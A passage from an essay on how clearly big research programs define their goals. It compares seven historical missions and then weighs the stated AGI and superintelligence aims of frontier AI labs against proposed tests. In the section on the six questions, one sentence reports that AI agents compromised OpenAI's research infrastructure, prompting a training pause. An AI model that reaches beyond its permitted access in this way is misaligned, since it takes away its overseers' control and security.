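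Competition is another possible explanation. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project brought its own deadline forward that autumn. The agencies credited better technology and more experience, but Celera very likely influenced the timing too. Competition from Celera cannot explain the progress before 1998, though. The project had published its genetic map in September 1994, a year early and in finer detail than planned, and was well on the way to beating its 1993 sequencing target when Venter made his announcement. The race also depended on having a clear goal, because two sides can only race to finish something if both know what counts as finishing.

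The case for blaming governance is stronger. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* (2015) faults a "political black box in Brussels" for producing the project, and contrasts it with the more open and competitive American brain initiative. Frégnac and Laurent offer a better comparison with the Commission's other flagship, which studied graphene and had the same funding program and planned budget. Research on a material has no obvious finishing point either, yet the graphene project had caused little controversy by 2014. Its executive board included the leaders of all its subprojects, while three people ran the Human Brain Project.

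This suggests that bad management, more than a vague goal, caused the revolt. But bad management does not explain why the project never produced the simulation, because the project replaced its leadership in 2015 and had eight more years to work on it. The more likely reason is that there was no known way to build the simulation.

The goal probably mattered most to the final judgment. If the Commission had specified in 2013 what a simulated brain had to do, Pipa and colleagues would have had to begin in 2024 by reporting that the project had not built one, though they could still have added that EBRAINS was worth the money.

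## Which features of a goal went with success or drift

The Human Genome Project had a clearer goal than the Human Brain Project and a better-known way to reach it. Across all seven programs, clearer goals came with better-known ways to reach them, so comparing the programs is not enough to tell which advantage mattered more.

### The seven programs compared

The table puts the six questions to each program's main goal and adds the result.

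| Program | End test | Stopping rule | Known route at the start | Main user | Outside judge | Written constraints | Outcome | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An explosion | None | Physics known, production uncertain | The funder | None on whether to continue | None | Bomb built in 1945 | None in the technical goal |
| Apollo | A landing and safe return | None | Mostly | The funder | The public for the landing, mainly NASA for safety | Date and safe return | Reached in 1969 | None |
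| War on Cancer | None in the Act | None | No | Doctors and patients | A panel with no test to apply | None | No general cure, but mortality later fell by a third | Hard to say |
| Fifth Generation | For speed, not intelligence | Funding in stages | For speed, not intelligence | Few outside the project | Evaluators from the same field | Planned length | Speed target met, no intelligent machine | None clear |
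| Strategic Computing | For demonstrations, not machine intelligence | Later funding depended on progress | No | Armed services, with uneven interest | None for the overall goal | Timetable for demonstrations | Useful parts, no general machine intelligence | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | A sequence meeting a published standard | A cost condition before large-scale sequencing | Yes, but too expensive | Mostly outside scientists | Other laboratories could check | Date and error rate | Finished in 2003 | None |
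| Human Brain Project | None agreed | A fixed end date | No | Outside scientists, many of them opposed | Reviewers appointed by the funder | Planned length and budget | Shared research tools, no simulation | Partly |

Of the seven programs, only the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project reached their main goals, and only those three had an end test for those goals. If the three successes were assigned at random, the chance of this exact match would be 1 in 35. This would be fairly good evidence if the programs had been drawn at random and their goals described before the results were known. It is weaker here because these programs are famous, and anyone describing their goals already knows how they ended.

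Whether a program had a known technical route fits the outcomes equally well. The same three programs began with a working basis in physics, rocketry or laboratory method, and the other four had none for their main goal. Separating the two explanations would require a program with a clear end test but no known route, or one with a vague goal but a well-understood route, and none of the seven fits either description.

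Smaller targets inside the programs offer a little evidence that a precise target does little for people who do not know how to approach it. NCI aimed to halve cancer mortality by 2000, a goal with a clear end test, and missed it badly. DARPA set a distance and a speed for its land vehicle to reach, but canceled the vehicle. ICOT's engineers did reach their speed target, which they could approach step by step.

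The remaining questions explain less about why programs succeeded or drifted. No program had a full stopping rule, so the lack of one cannot explain why some failed and others succeeded. The funder was also the user in the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which probably helped, but the genome project succeeded even though its users were mostly outside scientists. A written date helped NASA choose a route to the moon, but the Human Brain Project also had a fixed term and ended without a simulation.

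Drift was clearest in Strategic Computing and partial in the Human Brain Project, and neither had a test for whether its main goal had been met. Those two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, because a vague goal makes it easier for a program to drift but harder for anyone to detect the drift. A list of programs that drifted will therefore tend to leave out the ones with the vaguest goals. In the War on Cancer, for example, NCI had no legal objective to depart from.

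### Reviews of other missions

Seven cases are very few. In *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024) collected 28 papers describing 49 missions around the world. They classed 29 as ongoing, 16 as successes and 4 as failures, which would mean that 80 percent of finished missions succeed.

The reviewers warn that their collection probably overstates the true success rate, because researchers have more data on missions that survived, and the agencies in charge have reasons to play down those that didn't. None of the 49 evaluations compared a mission's benefits with its costs. Only about half of the missions had a deadline, and the people running at least four of them extended it.

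Missions built around technology or farming succeeded more often than those with broad social or environmental aims. *How Fares the Entrepreneurial State?* (Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues, 2024) extended the review to 51 missions and found the same difference. Richard Nelson, who asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* why a country that could reach the moon could not teach poor children to read, offered two explanations. Technological missions tend to have clearly defined parameters, and the problems that resisted solution had "no clear paths to a solution" given what people knew. The seven programs do not separate these two explanations.

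At least one closely defined technical mission, the Metroliner program, failed in its attempt to bring high-speed passenger trains to the United States during the same years as Apollo. The review also includes what looks like a case of drift. Australia paid for a project to reduce deforestation and carbon emissions in Indonesia, but the partners gradually scaled it down until it resembled a simple demonstration, amid delays, internal conflict and a lack of transparency.

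### Seven objections from Sweden

Henrekson and colleagues, who listed the War on Cancer among their overrated missions, draw seven lessons from it and other cases. They argue that missions cannot solve "wicked" problems, meaning complex ones that cut across many policy areas, and that policymakers lack the information to design missions well. They also argue that politicians and agencies serve their own interests and that interest groups capture missions. Finally, they object that missions distort competition, encourage firms to take risks at public expense, and are pursued without considering what else the money could buy.

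Most of these objections apply to any large government program, whether its goal is clear or vague. Two of the critics' cases are more useful for judging goals, because each had a number that outsiders could check.

In 1965 Sweden set out to end its housing shortage by building a million homes in ten years. By 1974 it had built 1,006,000. Yet about 20,000 apartments stood empty in the early 1970s, many buildings were later demolished at public expense, and the shortage persisted. Henrekson and colleagues blame rent control, which the building program left in place. Others, including Mazzucato, have treated the program as a success.

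US President Bill Clinton wanted 67.5 percent of households to own their homes by 2000. The rate rose from 64 percent in 1995 to 69 percent in 2005, then fell back to its earlier level after the financial crisis of 2008. Henrekson and colleagues think the push for ownership helped cause the crisis, though its causes are still disputed.

An end test can show that a government built a million homes, but not that a million homes would end the shortage. ICOT's target for inferences per second had the same problem, and a more exact target would not have fixed it.

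The critics also cite research showing that innovation agencies describe their own work too favorably and rely on external evaluations that tend to be positive without good evidence. An outside evaluator is therefore not necessarily independent of the agency.

Henrekson and colleagues' broader conclusions go further than their evidence. They looked for failed or overrated missions, and they say they do not mean to generalize from their three historical cases alone. Still, they conclude without qualification that missions cannot solve wicked problems. They rely partly on the review of 49 missions, which one of them, Christian Sandström, co-wrote, so the two works do not independently support each other.

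### What mission managers report

The OECD dismisses much of this criticism as traditional pro-market argument that hardly matches how missions work in practice. Its recent stocktake draws on a year of discussions between officials and researchers, a conference in Vienna and a consultation with responses from 30 mission programs. When managers described the strengths of their missions' framing, 20 percent of the responses concerned the involvement of outside partners and only 11 percent concerned measurable targets.

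This may partly reflect how few missions have such targets. In a 2022 survey that Demos Helsinki cites, only one in four practitioners said they had a clearly defined target. The OECD now recommends flexible plans with formal reviews built in from the start, and wants officials to accept that some missions will fail and may need to close. One manager said people get attached to missions and must learn to let them go.

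Scheduled reviews protect well against drift, provided that the people entitled to change the goal do so openly. But the OECD's evidence comes from managers describing what they find workable in their own programs. The OECD acknowledges that most of these missions are too new to judge, so nobody can yet say whether the flexible ones achieve more.

### Lessons from older research programs

Foray and colleagues summarize studies of public research programs in defense, farming, health and energy, and draw several lessons about design. Some of the programs had been running for decades.

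One recommendation is to keep a program's broad direction and funding stable. In a special issue article, Laura Anadon identifies unstable goals and funding as a crucial weakness of American energy research. Companies also have to invest heavily in new energy technology, and they hesitate if they expect the government to change course. Anadon also found that the United States gave each of its energy programs several goals, while newer British programs had one each. It was too early to tell which approach worked better.

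A goal can be stable in this sense even if the plan for reaching it changes. The genome project's agencies replaced their plan twice in eight years but kept aiming for the same sequence. NASA also changed its plan for reaching the moon while keeping the same goal.

Program managers should also stay in close contact with users without letting them take over. Foray and colleagues warn that established firms and user groups that gain control tend to steer research toward small improvements in what they already have. The navy stayed in close contact with DARPA's developers, but the army did not.

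When nobody knows which method will work, Foray and colleagues recommend supporting several and letting them compete. The Manhattan Project did this with uranium and plutonium. The genome agencies also paid for new sequencing methods while improving the old ones. Supporting several methods costs more and requires a common standard for deciding which one has won.

Charles Edquist and Jon Mikel Zabala-Iturriagagoitia reached a related conclusion from six cases in which public bodies bought new technology. Buyers did better when they specified what a product must do than when they specified how to build it. Kennedy's goal also specified the result rather than the method. If he had promised a landing by direct flight in a giant Nova rocket, NASA would have been committed to an option its engineers did not think they could finish in time.

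Such a functional specification is harder to write than it looks, because the buyer has to understand both the technology and the setting in which people will use it. Fiona Murray and colleagues found this in their study of the Automotive X Prize, whose organizers kept revising the winning criteria. They concluded that a prize is not a simple or easy tool. The organizers were trying to define an efficient car, a product that already existed and had measurable fuel consumption.

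All of these lessons come from case studies. They are sensible and broadly consistent with the seven programs, but no one tested them by comparing programs that followed the advice with similar ones that did not.

### Vague goals in American agencies

In public administration, Chun and Rainey (2005) tried to measure how vague goals were at 115 agencies in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*. They estimated how much room each agency's goals left for interpretation when staff turned them into instructions, judged results or ranked priorities. They then compared these estimates with federal employees' answers to a survey from 2000 about management, customer service, productivity and the quality of work.

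Chun and Rainey found that vaguer instructions and vaguer ways of judging results each went with worse performance on all four measures, after allowing for other differences between agencies. Unclear priorities went with less effective management. They measured performance by employees' opinions, which is a real weakness because people may think better of an agency when they understand what it expects of them.

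Few researchers had tested the idea on individual programs because, as Jung (2014) points out in *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, common measures for such different programs were scarce. The White House budget office under President George W. Bush provided a common measure when it began rating federal programs with a standard questionnaire. Using the ratings of 767 programs, Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, compared the wording of their goals in 2006 with their scores in 2007, allowing for size, budget growth, type of program and the agency in charge.

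| Kind of vagueness | Average share of a program's objectives or measures | Link with results score | Link with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concrete target | 31% | −0.247 | −0.296 |
| Annual and long-term goals not separated | 13% | −0.047 (not significant) | −0.076 |
| Measures output instead of outcome | 48% | −0.115 | −0.117 |

The links are measured in standard deviations, which show how widely programs differ. For example, a program that lacked targets for 64 percent of its objectives tended to have a modestly lower results score, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, than a similar program that lacked them for 31 percent. Jung's model, with every factor included, accounted for roughly 31 percent of the variation in results scores.

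Some of the link may come from the questionnaire. Officials asked whether a program's purpose was clear and whether it had specific annual measures, so vague programs lost points directly. Jung checked for this and found only a weak correlation between missing targets and the score for program design. The results score may also be skewed, because a program without targets will struggle to show that it has met any, however much good it does. Jung also found that clearer goals went with a higher rate of goal achievement in 97 agencies, but that rate depends on how difficult the agencies made their goals.

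Critics might also say that clear goals are easier to state for some programs than for others. Jung does not consider this a strong objection, since a specific goal also makes failure easier to detect. That answers the suspicion that clear goals only make a program look good, but easy work could still produce both clear goals and good results.

Other findings also suggest that a difficult, politically prominent task could lead to both a vague goal and a poor result, without either causing the other. In a companion paper, Chun and Rainey found that goal ambiguity was related to the complexity of the problem an agency dealt with. Lee (2006) found that agencies receiving more attention from Congress, the president and the media had vaguer priorities and vaguer ways of judging results.

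Most of the 767 programs were also very different from Apollo, and they included grants, loans and regulation. Jung's results are decent evidence that missing targets and lower ratings go together in ordinary government work, but weak evidence about inventing something new.

### Specific goals on unfamiliar tasks

Psychologists have better evidence of cause and effect, because they can assign goals to people at random. In 2002 Edwin Locke and Gary Latham summarized 35 years of research comparing people who had specific, difficult goals with people told to do their best. Specific, difficult goals improved performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations in different meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. An effect of half a standard deviation would put the average person with such a goal ahead of about 69 percent of those told to do their best.

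In a 1970s field study, Latham and a colleague worked with logging truck drivers who were carrying only about 60 percent of the legal load. The drivers already knew how to load a truck, and when given a goal of 94 percent, they soon reached about 90 percent.

The advantage can disappear when people have to learn the task first. In 1989 Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman reported experiments with an air traffic control simulation. Trainees given a specific performance goal early on did worse than trainees told to do their best, apparently because thinking about the goal took attention away from learning. Latham and Dawn Winters later found that a specific learning goal, such as discovering a certain number of useful strategies, helped on a complex task.

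A research program with no known way to reach its goal is more like the trainee than the truck driver. The genome agencies in effect set something close to a learning goal when they made cheaper sequencing their first priority and delayed large-scale work until they had it. DARPA's land vehicle, by contrast, had a public test every few months while researchers were still working out how a computer could detect a road.

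These experiments usually involve individuals working for hours or weeks. A program with thousands of researchers can assign some to learn and others to build, so the findings may not fully apply to it. Still, they give some reason to expect that the effect of a precise goal depends on whether people know how to do the work.

### The case for a loose goal

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman go further in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) and argue for avoiding ambitious objectives altogether. They argue that the discoveries on the way to a great invention rarely resemble it, so people who judge each step by how close it seems to the goal will reject the steps they need. For example, nobody trying to build a computer in 1850 would have started by improving the vacuum tube.

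Their best-known evidence comes from simulated robots in a maze. A program that selected the robots that ended up closer to the exit solved a difficult maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in dead ends near the exit. Selecting robots that ended up somewhere new, regardless of where the exit was, solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs.

The experiment is a good argument against choosing each step by how close it seems to a goal. It is a much weaker argument against having an end test, since Lehman and Stanley needed the maze's exit to count the successful runs. Trying another path also takes almost no effort in a simulation, while NASA could not have built thousands of unusual rockets to see what they led to.

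The discovery of cancer genes in normal cells offers some support for Stanley and Lehman, because the research behind it would have been hard to justify as a direct step toward a cure by 1976. But NCI could have funded the same work openly as basic research.

DARPA's usual practice falls between the two views. The agency's purpose is broad, and its program managers, who normally serve for only a few years, have a lot of freedom to start and drop projects. But they still have to answer Heilmeier's question about what final exam will show whether a program has succeeded. The agency can explore widely because it doesn't claim that all its programs share one goal. Strategic Computing was an exception, because its whole pyramid of projects was meant to lead to machine intelligence.

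Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues raised a different objection in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009). They argued that precise targets encourage people to cheat or to neglect everything else. One of their examples is the Ford Pinto, which Ford's managers wanted to weigh less than 2,000 pounds, cost less than $2,000 and go on sale quickly. According to the paper, Ford skipped safety checks to meet these targets, and the fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Locke and Latham replied that the paper relied on anecdotes and ignored much careful research.

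The objection holds for some targets. Jung found a mild sign of the problem in the federal ratings, where programs assessed in later years scored better on design, planning and management but no better on results. Managers may have learned to write better reports. But the usual remedy is to specify the goal more fully. Ford's goal had limits on weight, price and time but none on safety, so adding a safety limit would have improved it more than leaving the price unspecified.

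A loose goal is therefore reasonable when the sponsor admits to paying for exploration, the work can do little harm, and someone regularly decides whether to continue. It is much harder to defend when an organization raises money by promising a particular result, or when the work becomes more dangerous as it succeeds. People outside such a program need to know when it has reached a dangerous stage.

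### Hindsight and the choice of goals

A goal can look clearer after people have reached it. If the Human Genome Project had run out of money in 1996, critics could have blamed its failure on confusion over whose genome to sequence, how many errors to allow and whether the repetitive parts counted. These were real questions, but they seem minor now because the project answered them and finished.

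Fame also biases the comparison. People still discuss Apollo because it worked, and the War on Cancer because it was large and its supporters promised so much. Historians are unlikely to have written about a small program that had an exact goal and failed in its second year. If there were many such programs, their absence makes precise goals look more useful than they are.

Causation may also run the other way, with expected success leading sponsors to set precise goals. Kennedy picked the moon landing because his advisers thought the United States could do it before the Soviet Union. The genome agencies made their targets more demanding after sequencing had gone better than expected. In both cases, confidence about how to proceed came before the precise goal, and officials who lacked that confidence might sensibly have promised less. Sponsors who conclude from this pattern that they need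 a bold, exact target could end up making a promise like NCI's for 2015.

In a fairer test, researchers would record the goals of many programs at the start, along with experts' estimates of each program's chance of success, and then follow all of the programs to the end. They would then compare programs that had looked equally feasible but differed in how precisely they had stated their goals. None of the studies described here did this.

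An end test lets outsiders establish that a program has failed, as they could when NCI missed its target for 2000. That may make an end test worth having even if it does nothing to make success more likely.

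## What the frontier labs say they are building

Outsiders could use death certificates to check whether the National Cancer Institute met its target for 2000, but nobody has an equivalent way to check whether a frontier lab has built AGI or superintelligence. People at companies with a stake in the answer disagree about AGI. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. That same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

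### Things to build and effects to have

Some of the labs' stated aims describe a thing to build, and others describe the effect it should have on the world. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This aim describes an effect, so OpenAI could in principle meet it by helping someone else build AGI well.

OpenAI's leaders describe what they are building more loosely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", without distinguishing between them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company is more specific and says it wants to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

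| Lab | What it wants to build | What effect it wants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, superintelligence and an automated AI researcher | Benefit to all of humanity |
| Google DeepMind | The next generation of AI systems, and ultimately AGI | Advances in science and better lives for billions of people |
| Anthropic | Increasingly capable AI, with no named end product | A safe passage through the arrival of transformative AI |
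| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | People better able to pursue their own goals |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence", with limits on its autonomy | AI that stays in the service of people |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence, as its only product | Safety, as a property of the product |
| xAI | Advanced AI | A better understanding of the universe |

The entries for the last four labs are based on the announcements, made between 2023 and 2025, in which each lab adopted its goal. Google DeepMind describes its aims on its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more concrete account of success in a personal talk, defining it as building "increasingly powerful systems, potentially ones that eventually build themselves". That is a direction a lab could follow indefinitely.

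Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has the aim most like Kennedy's. It announced a single product and put a safety condition in its name.

A lab's aims for its effect on the world matter because they give people a reason to object when it does harm. But they are a poor guide to whether the lab has changed what it is building. OpenAI could switch from chatbots to robots and then to automated research, and truthfully say each time that it hoped to benefit humanity.

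### The six questions

None of the seven labs includes in its main aim a test for when that aim has been achieved. Several have promised to be careful along the way, but only OpenAI has published anything close to a rule for when to stop pursuing the goal. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. To apply this promise, someone would have to decide what counts as close to AGI. OpenAI has also said that it will slow or stop work it cannot make safe enough, and in the summer of 2026 it paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. The company decides when to pause and when to resume.

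The labs have a clearer technical route than the Human Brain Project had, because their method keeps producing more capable models. Whether the same method leads to superintelligence is unknown, and the labs are less confident about getting there safely. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems designing their own successors with little human help.

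Six of the labs have users who can tell them quickly whether a model is useful. Meta and Microsoft can put models into products that people already use, and OpenAI's own researchers depend on its agents every day. Safe Superintelligence is the exception, because it planned to sell nothing before superintelligence.

No outside judge decides whether any of these labs has reached its main goal. Independent groups test their models, but on particular abilities.

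Written constraints are more common. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say "safely", Microsoft says "humanist", and Safe Superintelligence says "safe". Anthropic also makes safety part of its aim, while Meta and xAI emphasize it less in their short statements. None of the seven labs says in its aim how much risk would be too much. Kennedy didn't either, but everyone would have known if an astronaut hadn't come home, whereas a superintelligent system could be unsafe for a long time before anybody noticed.

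### Five attempts at an end test

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is more concrete than "intelligence", but "most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people work or the wages they earn. The definition also does not exclude physical work, so a system that could do every office job but no manual work might pass or fail depending on the measure.

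Part of this definition can be tested now. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. That is impressive, given that a model could not do this work at all in a smaller trial in February. But a score of 65 percent does not mean that a model could do 65 percent of the jobs, and one small research group is not representative of the economy.

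In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Morris proposed levels of AGI that separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A "competent" general system matches at least the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks. The next two levels require matching the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level, which they called artificial superintelligence, requires outperforming everyone. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging", the lowest level.

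This is a useful scale but not yet a test, because Morris and colleagues did not fix a set of tasks. The choice of tasks would largely determine the result. According to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation. Astra would therefore rate much higher on a set of tasks weighted toward mathematics than on one weighted toward office work.

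Legg proposes a lower bar, which he calls "minimal AGI". According to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview, a system meets it by performing the basic cognitive functions that most people can. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, with full AGI following within a decade. He has suggested a two-stage test. A system would first have to match typical human performance on a large set of tasks. A team would then spend a month or two looking for any ordinary mental task at which it still failed.

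Anyone with access to a model could start the second stage of Legg's test now, and current models would probably fail it. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg and two colleagues launched in September 2026, said that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, though it expected those gaps to close soon. Legg's test is the most practical of the five because a single agreed failure is enough to show that a model does not yet pass. A pass would be less conclusive, since a different team might have found a failure.

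Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, also wants human-level ability across a broad range, but he proposes a much harder test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his "Einstein Test". A lab would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

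Current models cannot take this test, because their training data includes many discussions of relativity. A lab would have to train a new model on text from 1911 or earlier, which is far less text than models normally need. It would also have to keep out later material, such as a modern editor's notes in a scanned book, and decide how many hints to allow, since Einstein himself needed a friend, Marcel Grossmann, to show him the right mathematics. A system that passed would be remarkable, but failure would show little, because almost every human would fail too, including most of the people who easily meet Legg's standard.

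*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to define the term. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reasoning on new problems, vision and long-term memory, based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60 percent. Both scored almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

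Researchers could run these tests on current models, which would very likely score higher. A model that still could not store new memories would score at most 90 percent. The equal weights are hard to justify, because a memory failure might ruin a system's work on a long project while lowering its score by only 10 percentage points.

Of the five, only the levels scale defines superintelligence as well as AGI, and superintelligence is even harder to test for. One can test whether a system matches people by giving them the same tasks, but testing whether it far exceeds all of them requires tasks that nobody can do and whose answers somebody can still check. Mathematics has plenty of such tasks, but running a country doesn't, since experts could argue for years about whether a system's economic policy was better than any human's.

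Even a fixed test can give very different results depending on how people run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules an AI system has to work out. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when two settings were turned on that let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The genome agencies had to publish an error rate and a rule for gaps before "complete" had a clear meaning, and a test of AGI would need similar detail.

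### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

Many researchers have complained that AGI is badly defined. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the field should stop organizing itself around the idea. It describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and most of the traps concern how people define a goal.

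One problem is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing and never discuss whether they do. Musser gives an example in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were not very good at anything but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less data than today's models need. Both could agree that AGI is important while meaning different things by it.

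Vague goals also encourage bad science, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Researchers who have not said beforehand what would count against their claim can explore freely and then present whatever they found as what they set out to show. Defenders of the War on Cancer likewise chose what to count after seeing the results.

The paper's third objection is that definitions of intelligence look technical but include judgments about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter, for example, centers its definition on paid work, which includes writing advertisements but not raising one's own children. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also use this definition to illustrate a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in financial terms.

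"Generality debt", perhaps the most original of the six, can build up when researchers promise a general system but put off deciding what it is for. The decision gets harder the longer they wait. "General" might mean that a system handles many tasks, many kinds of data or problems unlike any in its training. These abilities need different tests and may need different designs.

They propose a larger number of highly specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and from the people the technology will affect. DARPA's usual portfolio of separate programs, each with its own final test, works somewhat like this. They concede that a better definition of AGI might be enough, but argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it offers one unifying vision, so splitting it into several specific goals would remove its appeal. They also think the term is now so hyped that no careful definition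 could rescue it.

They argue convincingly that the word "AGI" hides disagreement, and the dispute over Astra a year later supports them. They are less convincing on how much harm it does. Many of the problems they describe, such as chasing high benchmark scores, existed before AGI became fashionable, and their position paper cites examples of each without measuring how much AGI adds to them. The unifying goal they offer to people who insist on having one, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is even harder to test than AGI.

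### Progress without a definition

An obvious reply is that the labs have made extraordinary progress without a definition. Early in 2025, Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* quoted Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, who said that because the goal was so poorly defined "there's also no roadmap for reaching it". But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory.

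This is strong evidence that a research effort can go very fast with only a shared direction. None of the labs had to settle what AGI meant before training a model that was better at mathematics than the last one. A vague goal has not prevented technical success in AI, although the War on Cancer and the Human Brain Project might have suggested that it would.

But the results in mathematics also depended on precise goals. A mathematical conjecture is about as precise as a goal can be, and a computer can check a proof line by line. People also chose the problems, since VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda. The labs' overall direction produced capable models, and researchers then applied them to problems with a definitive test for success.

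The Riemann hypothesis also bears on whether a clear test or a known route matters more for success, which the seven programs left unsettled. Mathematicians had a clear test for 167 years but no route, and they had no proof until a new method came along. The comparison is loose because a conjecture is not a funded program, but it fits the view that the route matters more.

Defenders of the labs can also say that companies get tested all the time. DARPA's land vehicle had a public demonstration every few months, while the Human Brain Project waited over a year for its first review. A lab that releases a disappointing model hears from customers within days, and benchmarks provide feedback nearly as quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath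 in early 2026, and Fable 5 reached 88 percent later the same year.

Engineers can use these tests to check whether a model has improved, but the tests are only proxies for anything larger. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for them, much as a school might teach to an exam. Customers can tell a lab whether its model writes good software, but they have no particular reason to find out whether it is superintelligent or whether it endangers people who never bought it.

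### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set at least one goal that outsiders can examine more closely. In October 2025, Altman said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, 2025). OpenAI now gives March 2028 as the date for the AI researcher.

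On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that they also had more computing power.

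Most of these figures show how much researchers use the agents, not how good the agents are. A company could double the hours its agents worked by giving them useless tasks. The success rates are more relevant, and they rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. However, an AI system judged whether the tasks succeeded, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did.

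None of this contradicts the claim, because an intern works under direction and needs help. But OpenAI's definition does not specify how many tasks the system must complete or how often it may fail. The company also set the goal, explained what it meant, took the measurements and announced the result. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) therefore reported the success as one by OpenAI's own metrics. The goal was still much better than AGI, because it had a date and described a job that people recognize.

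The goal for 2028 is more demanding. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not believe in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible. Epoch AI tested a similar ability in the fall.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which AI models had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch chose a recent technique invented by humans, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialized chips. Neither had seen the paper describing the human technique, and neither had internet access. Epoch then compared the models' gains with those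 the human researchers reported in the paper.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared results after similar running times and excluded gains the rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

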